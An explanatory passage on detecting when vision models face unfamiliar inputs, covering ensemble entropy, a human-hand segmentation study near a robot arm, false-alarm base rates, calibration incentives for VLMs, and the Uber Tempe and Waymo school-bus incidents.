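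A third approach is to train several models and compare their predictions. The models start from different random parameters, so they tend to agree on inputs where the training data determines the answer and may disagree on others. The entropy of their averaged probabilities gives a single score. With two labels and base-2 logarithms, the score ranges from 0 for certainty to 1 for a 50–50 split.

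| Probability of "hand" from four models | Average | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1 |

The last two rows have the same entropy, but the models disagree in only one of them. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate models distinguishes the two cases, leaving 0.92 when the models disagree and 0 when they all give the same uncertain prediction. Neither measure helps if all the models learned the same shortcut, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

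### Gloves, interlocked fingers and motion blur

Jalayer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the third approach on a practical problem in *Testing human-hand segmentation on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data in human–robot interactions*. A robot that works beside people has to locate their hands, so the networks in the study performed segmentation, labelling each pixel as part of a hand or not.

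The researchers combined four networks of two designs and trained the combination separately on each of four existing image collections. They then filmed one or two people working with an industrial robot arm among tools. Some wore gloves, and some interlocked their fingers or crossed their hands, gestures that none of the four collections contained. The researchers labelled 20 frames per condition from each of two cameras.

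To set the threshold, they calculated the average entropy over the pixels marked as hand in each validation image, which came from the same collection as the training images. With Q₁ and Q₃ as the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of these averages, the threshold was

τ = Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

The detector flagged any test image above the cutoff as untrustworthy. The table compares two datasets. HAGS shows people with and without gloves beside a robot, and EgoHands shows everyday activities filmed from a head-worn camera. Overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area.

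| Condition | HAGS: overlap | HAGS: flagged | EgoHands: overlap | EgoHands: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.48 | 0% | 0.36 | 0% |
| One person, gloves | 0.47 | 0% | 0.18 | 20% |
| Two people | 0.36 | 75% | 0.31 | 8% |
| Two people, rare gestures | 0.24 | 98% | 0.05 | 51% |
| Two people, gloves and rare gestures | 0.23 | 97% | 0.06 | 18% |
| Motion blur | 0.28 | 50% | 0.10 | 4% |

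The networks trained on HAGS mostly behaved as one would hope. Gloves, which appeared in their training data, caused neither errors nor flags, while rare gestures caused both. But having two people in the picture was enough to trigger a flag in 75% of cases, so the gestures account for only part of the 98%.

With EgoHands, the networks found almost none of the blurred hands, yet the detector flagged only 4% of those images. On actual hand pixels, the networks' entropy was 0.13 for blurred images and 0.22 for clear ones, so their predictions were more confident for the blurred hands, even though they mistook most of them for background. The detector's score also covers only the pixels that the networks mark as hand, so a hand they miss completely adds nothing to it. This is a serious gap in a system meant to keep a robot away from people's hands.

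Jalayer and colleagues count it as a success that the detector flagged almost none of the images in familiar conditions. But the overlap on those images was below 0.5, compared with over 0.8 on the validation images. In one of them, the networks trained on EgoHands marked part of a hammer's wooden handle as hand, and the detector did not flag the result. The detector largely missed the distribution shift caused by the new room, robot and cameras.

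### One atypical hand in a thousand

The detector for HAGS raised no false alarms on 40 familiar images from the side camera. If the images were independent, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would also raise none about 13% of the time. The difference between 0% and 5% matters a lot when atypical inputs are rare.

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 hands have six fingers. A detector that flags 95% of atypical hands and 5% of typical ones would flag 95 six-fingered hands and 4,995 typical ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct. That share would be much higher where atypical hands are more common.

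| Share of atypical hands | Correct alarms per 100,000 hands | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16.1% |
| 1 in 4 | 23,750 | 3,750 | 86.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95.0% |

Researchers usually test detectors on sets with many unusual images, as in the last two rows. In the hand segmentation study, most test images showed conditions unfamiliar to the networks. If only 1 in 1,000 hands were atypical and the detector caught 95% of those, it would have to flag fewer than one typical hand in 1,000 for half of its alarms to be correct.

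A detector can be useful even if 98% of its alarms are false. Someone who checked only the 5,090 flagged hands would find 95 of the 100 six-fingered ones and avoid about 95% of the checking. Whether to act on every alarm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When 1 in 1,000 hands is six-fingered, doing so is worthwhile if missing one is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm (4,995 / 95).

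Uber faced this choice in Tempe. Hard braking for no reason can cause an accident, so the designers made the car wait a second before it acted on an alarm. A milder response, such as slowing down early for any object with an unstable label, would have made false alarms less harmful. Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45.

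### Why a sixth finger is hard to flag

The 95% in this example is too high for six-fingered hands. They have the skin, nails, joints and outline of ordinary hands, so they match everything a model has learned about hands except the number of fingers. A classifier with the labels "hand" and "foot" should correctly label them "hand" with high confidence, and their energy should also be low. The system is much more likely to flag a blurred photograph of an ordinary hand.

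Many scores also summarise the whole picture, which dilutes a small anomaly. Suppose a detector averages an unusualness score over 256 image tokens, with a normal value of 1 per token. A sixth finger affects five tokens and makes each of them ten times as unusual. The average rises to

(251 × 1 + 5 × 10) / 256 = 1.18

A photograph that is slightly too dark might raise all 256 tokens to 1.2 and get a higher score. Using the most unusual token instead of the average would avoid the dilution, but then a ring, a tattoo or a plaster could also cause the image to be flagged. These may be rare in the training images too, and the score doesn't indicate that the number of fingers matters and the ring doesn't.

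A detector that did respond to the number of fingers would have to count them, or do something equivalent, so it would have the same difficulties with counting that other models have. If the encoder has lost the extra finger, a score calculated from its output can't recover it. Several models trained on similar photographs would probably all have learned to predict five fingers, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a hand is typical. Trackers with a fixed skeleton have no place to record an extra finger, so they can't represent uncertainty about one.

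Out-of-distribution scores are therefore better suited to inputs that look strange as a whole, such as a hand in an unfamiliar glove.

### Expressing doubt in words

A VLM can also write that it isn't sure, but the evidence that VLMs do this at the right times is poor. On the atypical images in AdversarialAnatomyBench, models gave about 28 wrong answers for every "Unsure", and they were no more likely to express doubt than on typical images. A hospital that used the "Unsure" answers to decide which images a doctor should check would have done no better than choosing images at random.

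One likely reason is the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both "unsure" and a wrong answer earn nothing, guessing is always at least as good as admitting doubt. Now let a wrong answer cost c points. With a probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is better than nothing only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, and with c = 9, only when its confidence is above 90%.

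But a penalty works only if the model's confidence falls on the images it gets wrong. The earlier model, which answers "five" for every hand with a probability of 99.9%, is right on 99.9% of the 100,000 hands. Its confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's accuracy on average. Yet the model also assigns a probability of 99.9% to the wrong answer for every six-fingered hand, so even a penalty of 900 points wouldn't make it abstain. To find this problem, developers have to check calibration separately on atypical images, because checking it on a typical mix won't reveal it.

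Asking a model the same question several times is an easier substitute for an ensemble, but the answers can also agree when they are wrong. When Vo and colleagues questioned models repeatedly, the models mostly stuck to one answer, on a test where models were usually wrong.

A model's activations may be a better sign of error than its words. El-Shangiti and colleagues' error probes caught some miscounted shapes, but training the probes required examples of right and wrong answers. Developers would have to collect such examples for six-fingered hands first, so they would already know about the failure.

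### When a car asks for help

A system that notices its own uncertainty still needs a reliable way to resolve it. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The NTSB reports that the car then asked a remote assistance agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

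The incident was one of many. Blad reports that the Austin school district documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, some of them after Waymo had recalled about 3,000 vehicles for a software update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the US road safety regulator is examining whether the update worked, since most of the incidents came after it. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, so stopped buses can hardly be an unfamiliar input.

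In the Austin case, the software had stopped the car and sent the right question to a human agent, who gave the wrong answer. If most of the questions agents receive are false alarms, they may come to expect that nothing is wrong, which may have contributed to the error. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB cited research on this effect, which found that the less often an automated system fails, the worse people become at noticing when it does.
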